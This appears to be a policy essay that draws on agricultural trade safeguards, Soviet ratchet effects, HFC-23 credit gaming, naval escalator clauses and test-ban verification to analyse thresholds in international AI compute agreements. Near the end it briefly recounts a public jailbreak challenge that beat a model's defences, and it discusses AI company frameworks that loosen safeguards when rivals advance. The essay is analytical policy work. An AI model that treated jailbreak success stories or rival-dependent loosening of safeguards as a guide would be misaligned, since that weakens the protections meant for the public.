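If the reference price is 100, a shipment priced at 50 has a shortfall of 50. The extra duty is 30 per cent of 30 plus 50 per cent of 10, or 14 in total. The importer still pays less than the reference price.

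The reference price is almost 40 years old, and the agreement does not adjust it for inflation. If a product's price has risen by 3 per cent a year since 1987, it is now about three times the reference price and would have to fall by more than 70 per cent before any extra duty applied. If a product's price has stayed below its 1986–88 average, the trigger can apply to every shipment, year after year, without any sudden change. South Korea charged the extra duty on buckwheat and shelled groundnuts every year from 1995 to 2000, according to a technical note by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency.

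Valdés and Foster (2005), in *The New SSM*, suggest a reference price that follows the long-run trend in world prices. This would protect producers from an unusual slump but not from a lasting decline. They concede that any such trend is an imperfect guide to future prices, but it would at least keep the baseline from becoming steadily less relevant.

### How often governments act

Notifications to the WTO show that most governments with the right to use the agricultural safeguard have not used it.

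| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valdés and Foster | Notifications for 1995–2003 from 39 members with the right | 12 members took 1,285 actions; the EU, Poland, the United States and Japan took 87% of them |
| FAO | Notifications for 1995–2004 from 22 developing members with the right | Six members took 163 actions, about 1% of the possible number |
| United States | Notifications for 2009–2018 from 33 members with the right | Eight members acted, with about 35 volume and 97 price actions a year |

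The FAO calculated from import and consumption data for 1995 to 2002 that Costa Rica and Nicaragua could each have used the volume trigger twice, but neither did. Both used the price trigger for rice instead, Costa Rica in 1999 and 2002 and Nicaragua in 2002. The EU told the WTO for ten years in a row that it had made the volume safeguard "operational" for some fruit and vegetables but had not "invoked" it.

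The FAO suggests several reasons for such restraint. An extra duty has administrative costs, and a government may conclude that its farmers do not need one. Many developing countries can also simply raise their ordinary tariffs without any trigger, because they charge well below the maximum they have promised to respect. The FAO reports that many did so when food prices fell between 1998 and 2000. Valdés and Foster add that poorer countries often lack up-to-date import data.

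Governments' low use of these safeguards is therefore weak evidence that they would rarely use a trigger in an agreement that gave them no other way to respond. The records are also incomplete. Members filed 86 per cent of the annual reports due for 2009 to 2018, but only 10 per cent on time, and only Japan met every deadline.

Safeguards may affect little trade even when they are used often. Between 2012 and 2018, American price-based safeguard actions affected an average of 5 per cent of imports in the tariff lines concerned. The share falls below 0.1 per cent when the import total includes similar products that entered within quotas.

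### Early shipments, other products and other origins

Both agricultural triggers are kinks, because the extra duty under the volume trigger applies only to tonnes that arrive after it takes effect, and the duty under the price trigger increases gradually. Exporters as a group therefore lose little by slightly exceeding a trigger, but each importer has a reason to bring its own cargo in first. If the duty is about to rise from 60 to 80 per cent and storage costs 1 per cent of the cargo's value a month, importing several months early is worthwhile. When many importers do this, imports reach the trigger sooner.

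Importers can plan for the safeguard because governments publish the trigger levels. The US trigger for beef in 2024, for example, was 372,197 tonnes (Foreign Agricultural Service's *WTO Agricultural Quantity-Based Safeguard Trigger Levels*). Article 5 exempts cargo already on its way under an earlier contract, but lets the government count it toward the following year's trigger. The exemption avoids penalising importers who had no warning, and the counting rule makes a rush somewhat costly for those who did. A literature search found no study that measures how much cargo importers bring forward.

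An importer facing the price trigger gains nothing by importing sooner, but it may gain by declaring a higher price than it paid. In the earlier example, each extra unit of declared price reduces the extra duty by 0.5. If the ordinary duty is 20 per cent of the declared price, that unit also raises the ordinary duty by 0.2, so the importer saves a net 0.3.

Trade can also move to a related product. In April 2004, Taiwan (Chinese Taipei in the WTO) applied the volume safeguard to 24 tariff lines for rice and rice products, including flour and pasta. In September 2002, the Philippines applied safeguards to both fresh and preserved poultry. Both governments may have wanted to stop importers from switching to a processed version, though the FAO's records would look the same if imports of all these products had surged independently.

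Exempting some countries creates a similar opening. The American steel measures of 2002 generally excluded imports from countries that had preferential trade agreements with the United States, so buyers could switch to suppliers there. The EU's safeguard rules for the South American bloc Mercosur normally exempt Paraguay from a measure against the whole bloc, and direct the European Commission to alert customs authorities if goods start arriving by new routes. The drafters clearly expected some diversion, but neither case shows how much occurred.

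### The dispute that helped end the Doha talks

Most developing countries do not have the Article 5 right because they did not convert quotas into tariffs in the Uruguay Round. The FAO studied imports of eight groups of food in 27 developing countries, only three of which had the right. It counted a surge in any year between 1984 and 2000 when a country's imports of a food were at least 20 per cent above their five-year moving average, and found surges in about a third of the years on average. This measure may exaggerate how often surges happened. If the average covers the five preceding years, steady growth of 6.5 per cent a year would count as a surge every year.

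In 2004, during the Doha Round of trade talks, WTO members agreed to create a special safeguard mechanism for developing countries. The G-33, a group of developing countries, wanted it to cover all farm products, have both volume and price triggers, and operate automatically. Richer exporting countries wanted to limit the products it covered. A technical draft from 2003 had suggested a volume trigger of 125 per cent of the three-year average import volume and an extra duty of up to 30 per cent of the product's value.

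Ministers tried to settle the terms in Geneva in July 2008. The hardest question was how far imports had to rise before a country could exceed the tariff ceiling it had accepted before the round. Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, proposed a trigger of 140 per cent of average imports, and the United States would not accept a lower one. India and the G-33 wanted 110 per cent. India argued that many small farmers would be ruined before imports had risen by 40 per cent. The United States feared that a low trigger would let countries block the ordinary growth of trade.

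These positions were even further apart than the percentages make them look. Against a three-year average, a 110 per cent trigger permits steady growth of about 5 per cent a year, and a 140 per cent trigger nearly 19 per cent. The American fear was reasonable, since many growing markets would exceed 5 per cent. The Indian objection was too, because a farmer with no savings may not survive even one bad season. No single percentage could satisfy both sides. The disagreement was a major factor in the breakdown of the talks, according to Purdue University's *Trade safeguards would hurt, not help, developing countries* (2010).

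Purdue's economic analysis concluded that the proposed triggers would harm the countries that used them. Valdés and Foster give one reason a volume trigger might do so: after a bad harvest, a country imports more food just as domestic prices are rising, so an extra duty makes scarce food even more expensive. They would use only a price trigger. South Centre (2015), a research body that belongs to developing countries, argued against the fear that governments would overuse the mechanism. The FAO agreed, pointing to the limited use of Article 5. But many of the governments that refrained from using Article 5 could raise their tariffs anyway, which weakens that evidence. The G-33 was still submitting proposals in December 2015.

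### Bargaining over the EU-Mercosur thresholds

European farmers face new competition under the EU's trade agreement with the Mercosur countries (Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay). The EU therefore wrote its own rules for withdrawing the agreement's tariff cuts on farm products if imports harm its producers. The argument in 2025 and 2026 was about when the Commission should investigate imports of sensitive products such as beef, poultry, sugar and honey.

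The Commission proposed a threshold of 10 per cent growth a year. On 16 December 2025 the Parliament voted for an average of 5 per cent over three years (European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, partial vote at 1st reading/single reading* (2025)). Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states compromised on 8 per cent the next day. The presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, then suggested accepting the Parliament's 5 per cent (Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026)). The Parliament approved the result in February by 483 votes to 102.

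The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/687* (2026) contains the final thresholds. The Commission will normally treat either of these combinations as sufficient initial evidence of injury:

- The volume of preferential imports is more than 5 per cent above its three-year average, and their price is at least 5 per cent below the domestic price.
- The price of preferential imports is more than 5 per cent below its three-year average and at least 5 per cent below the domestic price.

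The change from 10 to 5 per cent more than halved the permitted growth, because the baseline also changed to a three-year average. Imports growing steadily at 10 per cent a year are about 21 per cent above their three-year average, while the final volume threshold permits steady growth of only about 2.4 per cent a year. Imports would grow faster than that in many ordinary years, so separating harmful imports from harmless ones depends mostly on the price condition. The baseline will also be hard to apply at first, because preferential imports under a new agreement start from zero and the regulation has no rule for calculating a three-year average before three years have passed.

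Crossing a threshold starts an investigation, in which the Commission must still show serious injury and link it to the agreement before imposing a duty. It aims to decide within four months for sensitive products, and in urgent cases it must adopt provisional measures within 21 days of opening the investigation. A low threshold therefore harms exporters less than it would under Article 5, where passing the trigger is enough to permit a duty. This follows the same principle as Heim and Koessler's advice to attach only mild requirements to crude metrics. The Commission may also act when exporters stay below 5 per cent, if there are other signs that an industry is in trouble. That reduces the incentive to stop just under the threshold but makes the rule less predictable.

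### Can temporary protection preserve an agreement?

Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger gave the main economic argument for safeguards in *A Theory of Managed Trade* (1990). In their model, no court can force a government to keep its promise of low tariffs. Each government compares what it would gain now by breaking the agreement with what it would lose later when its partner retaliated. It keeps the agreement only if

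immediate gain from breaking it ≤ value of future cooperation.

A government that breaks a tariff promise gains immediately by taxing imports at the exporter's expense, so the gain increases when imports surge. The value of future cooperation hardly changes if the surge is temporary. A government that would easily keep its promise in a normal year may therefore break it during a surge.

Suppose future cooperation is worth 8 to a government. Breaking the agreement would gain it 5 in a normal year, so it complies, but 12 during an import surge, so it breaks the agreement. If the agreement permits a moderate extra duty during the surge, the duty reduces imports and gives the government part of that benefit. Breaking the agreement might then gain it only 7 more, which is less than the 8 it would lose, so it still complies. Both countries would prefer lower tariffs throughout, but a temporary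 increase is better for them than a tariff war.

The argument depends on the surge being short. If imports are going to stay high, future cooperation also becomes more valuable, so the government has less need for an extra duty in order to stay in the agreement. The model therefore gives little support for a duty that returns every year.

Critics reply that an industry that expects help during a surge has reason to lobby for it and less reason to become competitive. Hallaert (2005), in *Special Agricultural Safeguards*, argues that governments have often used the agricultural safeguard for prolonged protection, against the spirit of the agreement. South Korea's repeated duties on buckwheat and groundnuts support this claim, though the small number of users suggests that this misuse was not widespread. These records don't show whether the agreement would have collapsed without the safeguard.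 Hallaert's criticism is compatible with Bagwell and Staiger's account of why governments want an exception, because it concerns how some governments use it.

### Limits on duration and reuse

Time limits are the main defence against prolonged protection. The longest limits apply to general safeguards, which need the most proof.

| | General safeguard | Agricultural volume trigger | EU-Mercosur safeguard |
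|---|---|---|---|
| Initial limit | 4 years | End of the year | 2 years |
| Limit with extensions | 8 years | No extension | 4 years |
| Wait before reuse | As long as the previous measure lasted | None | Half as long as the previous measure lasted |

A short time limit on a safeguard does little if governments can reimpose it soon afterward. The agricultural duty ends in December, but it can start again in the new year if imports pass the trigger, and the FAO found products on which governments had imposed it for several years in a row. Under the general rules, a government that used the full eight years would have to wait another eight, so it could protect an industry for at most half the time. Under the EU-Mercosur rules, four years of protection followed by a two-year wait would allow protection for two-thirds of the time, if the Commission could show serious injury on each occasion.

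If a safeguard measure lasts more than a year, the Agreement on Safeguards also requires the government to relax it at regular intervals, which gives the industry a schedule for adjusting. The government is also supposed to offer compensation, usually lower tariffs on other goods. If it cannot agree on compensation with the exporting countries, they may withdraw concessions of equal value. However, they must wait three years if the measure is lawful and imports have risen in absolute terms, so the importing country may lose no concessions during the first three years of protection. Exporters have no right to retaliate against safeguards under Article 5 of the Agreement on Agriculture.

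The Commission can extend most EU-Mercosur safeguards beyond two years only if it has evidence that the European industry is adjusting. But it must extend safeguards on sensitive products whenever protection is still necessary to prevent or remedy serious injury, even if the industry has made no effort to adjust.

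## Ratchet effects when past behaviour sets the next limit

Agricultural safeguards compare this year's imports with those of earlier years, so imports in one year affect how much exporters can sell the next year without an extra duty. Any rule of this kind gives the parties a reason to change their behaviour now to influence their later limits.

The word "ratchet" has three meanings here. For economists, it usually means that good performance raises the next target. It can also mean a rule that can only tighten. Under the Paris Agreement, for example, each country's new climate pledge is supposed to go beyond its last. Finally, it can mean a limit that loosens each time someone exceeds it, as an escalator clause in an arms treaty allows.

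A producer whose target rises with its output has reason to produce less. A country that can't take back a pledge has reason to promise little and to delay its promise. Countries had to submit new climate pledges by February 2025, but only 57 of the 194 parties had done so by September (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Many of the delays probably had other causes. Under an escalator clause, each party has reason to watch its rivals closely, and perhaps to exaggerate what those rivals are doing.

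### Why a capable factory holds back

Economists first studied the first kind of ratchet in centrally planned economies. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models an enterprise that weighs today's reward against harder targets later. If a factory earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above its target, and next year's target rises by half of any extra output, an extra unit adds 1 to this year's bonus and takes 0.5 from next year's. If we ignore interest, the factory behaves as if the bonus were half as large.

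In that example, the factory knows in advance how its target will move. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) assumes instead that the planner makes no promise about next year. The planner also doesn't know how productive the factory is, but can learn from its output. The factory receives a bonus for each unit above a quota.

In a numerical example with two kinds of factory, making y units costs y²/(2θ), where θ is the factory's productivity, and each factory earns a bonus of 1 for every unit above its quota. A weak factory has a θ of 100 and makes the most profit by producing 100 units. A capable factory has a θ of 200 and makes the most profit by producing 200. The planner sets the quota at 50, the highest that keeps a weak factory in business, because the factory then earns 50 and spends 50. A capable factory earns 150 and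 spends 100, for a profit of 50.

| Capable factory's output in year 1 | Profit in year 1 | Quota in year 2 | Profit in year 2 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 units | 25 | 50 | 50 | 75 |

If the factory produces 200 units, the planner sees that the factory is capable and raises the quota to 100, which leaves the factory no profit. If the factory imitates a weak one, it gives up 25 in profit in the first year but makes 50 in the second. It therefore holds back, unless it values next year's profit at less than half of this year's.

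Freixas and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how much a capable factory loses now by hiding its capability compared with what it gains later. Every capable factory hides if the immediate loss is small enough, and none do if it is large enough. In between, a capable factory hides some of the time, so the planner cannot be sure whether a factory with low output is hiding its capability or is less capable.

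The planner can discourage hiding by raising the first-year bonus. At a bonus of 1.5, a capable factory would lose about 56 by imitating a weak one and would still gain only 50 later, so it would produce at full capacity. But the planner would then pay every factory more. Freixas and colleagues also found cases in which the planner does best by offering terms that weak factories can't accept, even though it would want to keep them in a one-year plan. If an AI agreement used similar terms to make the leading developers reveal their capacity, it could drive the weaker ones out.

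If the planner promised not to raise the quota, the capable factory would have no reason to hide its capability. With a fixed quota of 50, it would produce 400 units over the two years instead of 300, although the planner would have to leave it a profit of 50 each year. Freixas and colleagues prove that a planner who can commit is never worse off. They suggest that real planners don't commit because their successors may not feel bound, because long plans take a lot of work to write, and because planners later learn things they want to use. The last reason is especially strong for AI, where a limit written today could be based on outdated knowledge within a year.

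Tirole and Laffont (1988) studied a producer that may quit after seeing the second-year terms. A party that can withdraw from an AI agreement in the same way could take the gains from generous early terms and leave before the terms become stricter.

The evidence on how planners and managers behave is mixed. The economist David Granick claimed in 1980 to have shown statistically that Soviet planners did not raise targets after good results. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* disputes this with East German data showing that planners adjusted targets partly in response to performance. Keren, Miller and Thornton, in *The Ratchet*, calculated that under the traditional Soviet bonus scheme the ratchet would typically, but not always, push output below capacity.

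*The Ratchet Effect* uses nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019. The managers' companies raised targets after good performance, but the managers then found the new targets easier to reach, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The result was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, which is consistent with the argument about promises. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them. An agreement between two great powers is closer to the experiment without competition, since neither can easily find another partner.

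### When activity earns a higher allowance

If a compute agreement bases a party's next limit on its past activity, the party has reason to expand early to secure a higher limit. A factory whose quota depends on past output has the opposite incentive, which is to hold back production so that its next quota stays low.

In the agreement between A and B, a training run may be up to twice the size of a party's largest run in the previous 12 months. Suppose A needs only a 100-unit run this year, which would set next year's limit at 200 units. Training a 200-unit model it doesn't need would raise that limit to 400. If each unit of compute costs 1, the extra 100 units used this year are worthwhile when the extra 200 units allowed next year bring an average net benefit of more than 0.5 each.

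Each extra unit this year raises next year's limit by 1 + g units, where g is the permitted growth rate. Lowering g to 10 per cent would make padding less productive, because an extra unit would add only 1.1 units to the limit. But a low g also makes the limit bind more tightly, which raises the value of each unit added to it.

The needless run doesn't have to produce anything useful. A could train on worthless data and delete the model, in which case the agreement would only have caused A to waste electricity and chip time. If A trains a real model, the agreement has brought forward the growth it was meant to slow.

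The same rule penalises restraint. If A cuts its largest run to 50 units after a safety scare, it can run at most 100 the next year and 200 the year after. Had it stayed at 100, it could have run 200 and then 400. The one-year cut leaves A a year behind for as long as it grows at the maximum rate. A developer that sees a warning sign therefore has a reason to keep training at full size.

The choice of baseline changes both incentives. In the table, a party has always trained 100 units and may therefore train 200. It then departs from its usual level for one year.

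| Baseline | Effect on the limit of a needless 200-unit year | Effect of a cautious 50-unit year |
|---|---|---|
| Previous year | +200 for one year | −100 for one year |
| Average of the last three years | +67 for three years | −33 for three years |
| Highest ever | +200 permanently | None |
| Fixed past year | None | None |

A three-year average spreads the effects out but doesn't remove them. Only a fixed baseline removes both incentives, and only if the reference year ends before the parties start to expect an agreement. Otherwise they can inflate the baseline during negotiations.

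A fixed baseline also preserves the differences between parties in the reference year. If A had trained 100 units and a newcomer 10, limits of twice the baseline would be 200 and 20, however much their needs changed. If the limits doubled every year, the newcomer's would still be a tenth of A's, and the absolute gap would grow. A party that happened to be cautious in the reference year would have a lower limit indefinitely.

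This could be a serious obstacle to an agreement between the United States and China. Finke assumes that American models remain about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that lag came entirely from compute, and compute had been growing fourfold a year, Chinese runs would be about 45 per cent as large as American ones. A fixed baseline would write that ratio into the agreement, so China would have good reason to ask for different terms.

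### Factories that made more waste to earn credits

The best measurements of this behaviour come from carbon markets. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), projects in developing countries could earn credits for preventing emissions, and industrialised countries could use those credits. Some projects were at plants making HCFC-22, whose production also creates the waste gas HFC-23.

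A tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the plants could destroy it cheaply. A plant that made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 with a waste rate of 3 per cent could destroy 300 tonnes of HFC-23 and earn about 3.5 million credits. With a cleaner rate of 1.5 per cent, it would earn half as many.

The drafters had foreseen this and set two caps based on past performance. A plant could earn credits on no more HCFC-22 than it had made in its highest-output year between 2000 and 2004. The waste rate used to calculate credits could not exceed the plant's lowest annual rate in that period or 3 per cent, whichever was lower.

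The caps did not stop plants from producing waste for credit. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits, and that their total HCFC-22 output seemed to depend mainly on the CDM's rules. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, reported in its *AM0001 Revision request* (2010) that most plants ran just above the highest waste rate that earned credits. Two of them had much lower rates when they could not claim credits.

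Waste rates also vary for technical reasons, such as the age of the catalyst and how hard the plant is running, so a change at one plant proves little. But the CDM Methodologies Panel, which advised the board that ran the scheme, pointed out that plants normally have an incentive to keep waste low to avoid losing fluorine. Technical variation doesn't easily explain why several plants had lower waste rates when no credits were available.

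These plants inflated their emissions in the years when they earned credits, which shows that producers will raise an activity they are supposed to reduce when a rule rewards a high starting point. The studies do not show that the plants did so in the reference years, so the case differs slightly from the padding that A might do before an agreement. Over-crediting also does not prove that the scheme raised total emissions, because the caps denied credit for some genuine reductions, and by one estimate the two errors nearly cancelled out.

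Russia provides a comparison without effective caps. It took part in joint implementation, a parallel Kyoto scheme in which the host country usually approved projects and issued the credits itself. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examines four Russian plants. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that three of them had lost their safeguards and the fourth had never had any.

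At one of these plants, the waste rate for SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas, rose from a historical 2 per cent to 16.9 per cent after the plant began claiming credits. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that output of the main product did not rise correspondingly at two or more plants. Higher sales therefore can't explain the extra waste.

The contrast suggests that caps based on past years limited the inflation but did not prevent it. It also shows the danger of letting a government certify its own companies' baselines. Russia lost almost nothing by giving away excess credits because its Kyoto target was so easy to meet. A government that wanted its companies to have high compute limits would have even less reason to check their past figures strictly.

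In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) argues that a better baseline would not solve the underlying problem. Suppose a plant would emit 100 units, or 10 with a device that destroys its waste, while the owner's next-best business would emit 5. The owner will build the plant only if it earns credits. The board that issues the credits would prefer the other business, and may say it will refuse to credit the plant. But once the plant exists, emissions will be 100 if the board refuses and 10 if it agrees, so it agrees. The owner expects this and builds the plant. Emissions end up at 10 instead of 5, even though nobody has deceived the board.

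Repeating the game doesn't help in Calel's model either. A developer who always builds gets the best result every time, so the board gains nothing by being tough. The board would need a way to commit itself to refusing, or someone would have to pay for the reductions directly.

An AI developer could put the same pressure on an agreement. If A has already trained a 1,000-unit model and offers to add safeguards only in return for a higher limit, B may accept because it prefers a safer large model to a less safe one. A would then have reason to train the model first and negotiate afterwards. This tactic works less well if A also fears the model, because Calel's result depends on the developer bearing only a small part of the harm.

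The CDM's officials later considered giving plants a common benchmark instead of one based on each plant's own history. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* discusses a uniform waste rate of 1.0 per cent, or a higher rate such as 1.2 per cent for plants whose uncredited production lines also burned their HFC-23. An owner cannot raise a common rate by polluting more, but a plant that is already clean may still earn credits for doing nothing new.

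### The naval escalator clauses

The Washington treaty left the number of cruisers unlimited. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then set totals for the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy did not accept these totals, so Article 21 contained an escalator clause. If one of the three countries decided that new ships built by a country not bound by the totals materially affected its security, it could increase its own tonnage after notifying the other two and giving its reasons. The other two could then increase theirs in proportion.

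A government could use the clause without anyone's permission, because it judged for itself whether the condition was met. But it had to announce the size of the increase and the type of ship. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

The second London treaty, signed in March 1936, had different escalator clauses for battleships. Japan had walked out of the conference in January, and only the United States, Britain and France signed. They lowered the maximum gun calibre from 16 inches to 14, on condition that Japan and Italy accepted the lower limit by April 1937. The limit would return to 16 inches if either country refused, as Japan did.

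The treaty also let its members exceed the 35,000-ton limit if a navy outside the treaty built larger ships. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan for an assurance that it was not building such ships, and Japan declined. In June the three governments agreed to raise the limit.

| Date | Maximum gun calibre | Maximum battleship displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty, 1922 | 16 inches | 35,000 tons |
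| Second London treaty, March 1936 | 14 inches | 35,000 tons |
| April 1937 | 16 inches | 35,000 tons |
| June 1938 | 16 inches | 45,000 tons |

The dates suggest that the clause in this table followed an escalation Japan had already begun, rather than driving an arms race. Japan laid down the battleship Yamato in November 1937, seven months before the tonnage limit rose, and its designers had started work before the second London treaty existed. The ship had 18.1-inch guns and a standard displacement of about 64,000 tons, far above even the new limit.

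The clause affected what the members built. The United States designed its North Carolina-class battleships for 14-inch guns but gave them 16-inch guns after Japan's refusal. Britain had needed to order its guns earlier, so its King George V class kept 14-inch guns. The United States later designed its Iowa class to the new limit of 45,000 tons. Without the clause, it seems more likely that the United States would have left the treaty than stayed at the lower limits.

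Blaming an escalator clause for escalation would require evidence that a member used it as an excuse to expand, or went further than its rival had. The 1938 decision came close to a different failure. The three governments did not know what Japan was building and raised the limit because it refused to tell them. They happened to be right, but if Japan had been secretive about ordinary 35,000-ton ships, its silence would still have led to larger ones. AI companies are at least as secretive about unfinished models as navies were about unfinished ships.

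### Safeguards that depend on a rival

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says the 10^26 FLOP threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. A rising threshold suits a duty to report and be tested. It also resembles an escalator clause, because as the leading developers train larger models, the threshold rises and other developers eventually escape scrutiny at the old level. The leaders gain little from this, since their largest runs stay above the threshold, so they have no strong reason to train larger models just to raise it.

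The policies in which AI companies set their own capability thresholds are closer to the naval clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

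Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework had no comparable procedure, but it said the value of its measures to society depended on other developers providing similar protection. This leaves room to relax the measures.

Anthropic's policy had included a similar exception since 2024. The company might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company went further in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

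A pause that depends on having a lead can bind at most one company. If three companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so the condition would stop nobody even if all three adopted it. Yet companies have the most reason to hurry when the race is close. They can fairly reply that a pause by one company would achieve little if the others continued. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they favoured a slower pace but doubted an international agreement was feasible.

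These clauses could also cause escalation in a way that the naval ones did not. One company might lower its safeguards because it believed a second was about to do so, and the second might then lower its own in response, fulfilling the first company's prediction. OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than its rival would stop this spiral if both companies adopted it, since each would have to stay stricter than the other and neither could move first. The condition works only if a company can find out what safeguards its rival has.

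The 1930 treaty also let the other members expand only in proportion to the announced increase. None of the company clauses ties the size of the reduction in safeguards to how far the rival has gone.

### Who may raise a limit, and on what evidence

A limit could instead loosen when the danger has fallen, regardless of what anyone has trained in the past. Finke calls the test for such a change a relaxation condition. He assumes a cap on training compute that rises in steps, with NATO's members and China inside the agreement and some weaker AI developers outside it. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed specified the conditions under which success would end the agreement. They mainly set out how an unhappy member may leave.

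Finke would judge a relaxation condition first by its accuracy, meaning how well it captures whether the risk has been dealt with. After that come how much sovereignty it preserves, how easily the parties can verify it, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties. The conditions he considers would create incentives of their own:

| Condition for raising the limit | Evidence needed | How it could go wrong |
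|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | The calendar | Developers prepare to expand as soon as it arrives |
| No serious AI incidents | Records of harm | Someone who wants the limit to stay could cause an incident |
| Enough progress in safety | The judgement of an expert council | The council and the governments may weigh risks differently |
| A global AI project exists | Participation by the required states | A required state could stay out to keep the limit in force |
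| Extraordinary events | A party's own explanation for leaving | Other parties may not accept it |

None of these conditions rewards a party for a needless training run or penalises it for a cautious year. But a developer with money at stake will still work towards whatever the condition measures. Finke therefore wants conditions that stay accurate even when someone tries to meet them without reducing the risk.

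A test of one company's defences against jailbreaks illustrates the difficulty. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council that had raised the limit after the first test would have relied on a result that did not hold up in the public challenge.

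Finke recommends leaving the final safety test to be settled during a five-year agreement. A new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the agreement's limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and wider social disruption, and the parties would have to approve them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The people proposing the conditions would therefore have had five years to study the problem, but they couldn't impose a rule that governments reject.

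It also lets a party escape the limit simply by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing the extension. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen subset of the parties might be enough. That would make this strategy harder, but it would also give the excluded parties less reason to sign.

A party could also withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke has in mind an outside state that obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could respond before the outsider caught up. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

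Withdrawal can be defended on similar grounds to the 1930 escalator clause, Article 21, because both protect members against a country that never signed. But withdrawal frees a member from every limit, while a country that invoked Article 21 was still bound by the rest of the treaty. A similar clause in an AI agreement could let members raise the compute limit only as far as the outsider's largest confirmed run. Members would first have to confirm the size of that run, which would be hard because the outsider never agreed to inspections.

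## Measurement error and automatic responses

The people who apply a trigger see only an estimate of the metric. In a false alarm, the estimate is above the threshold but the true value is not. In a missed breach, the true value is above the threshold but the estimate is not. Both errors shaped the history of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons. (Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

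### How often a 150-kiloton alarm is wrong

American seismologists measured Soviet tests from abroad, using the waves that an underground explosion sends through the Earth. The US government put their accuracy at a factor of two. In 95 cases out of 100, the true yield would lie between half the estimate and twice the estimate. Suppose that the logarithm of the estimate follows a normal distribution around the logarithm of the true yield, so that the error is lognormal. Its standard deviation is then ln 2 / 1.96, or about 0.354. The chance that a test of true yield Y reads above an alarm line L is

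1 − Φ(ln(L/Y) / 0.354),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the line at 150 kilotons, a lawful test of 120 kilotons reads above it about 26 per cent of the time, and an unlawful test of 200 reads below it about 21 per cent of the time. A government can move the line at which it raises the alarm without changing the legal limit:

| Alarm line (kilotons) | False alarm, 120-kiloton test | False alarm, 150-kiloton test | Missed breach, 200-kiloton test | Missed breach, 300-kiloton test |
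|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 74% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 150 | 26% | 50% | 21% | 2.5% |
| 185 | 11% | 28% | 41% | 9% |
| 225 | 4% | 13% | 63% | 21% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 87% | 50% |

Each step down the table reduces false alarms but increases missed breaches, and only better measurement reduces both. If estimates were accurate to within a factor of 1.3, an alarm set at 150 kilotons would go off falsely for about 5 per cent of 120-kiloton tests and miss about 2 per cent of 200-kiloton tests.

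The chance of a misleading result also depends on the number of tests. If a country carries out ten tests of 120 kilotons, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one is measured above 150 kilotons, but if it carries out three tests of 200 kilotons, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that all three are measured below 150. One high reading from a country that tests often is therefore weak evidence of cheating, while a long run of low readings is strong evidence of compliance.

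The share of genuine alarms also depends on how common cheating is. If 95 of every 100 tests yield 120 kilotons and the other five yield 200, about 25 lawful tests and four unlawful ones will be measured at above 150, so roughly six in seven alarms will be false.

### The accusations against the Soviet Union

The limit was a political choice. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the American arms-control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. The limit took effect only in 1976, so both sides had almost two years to test larger weapons first. Each assumed that the other had already collected the data it needed, which made a later breach seem less valuable.

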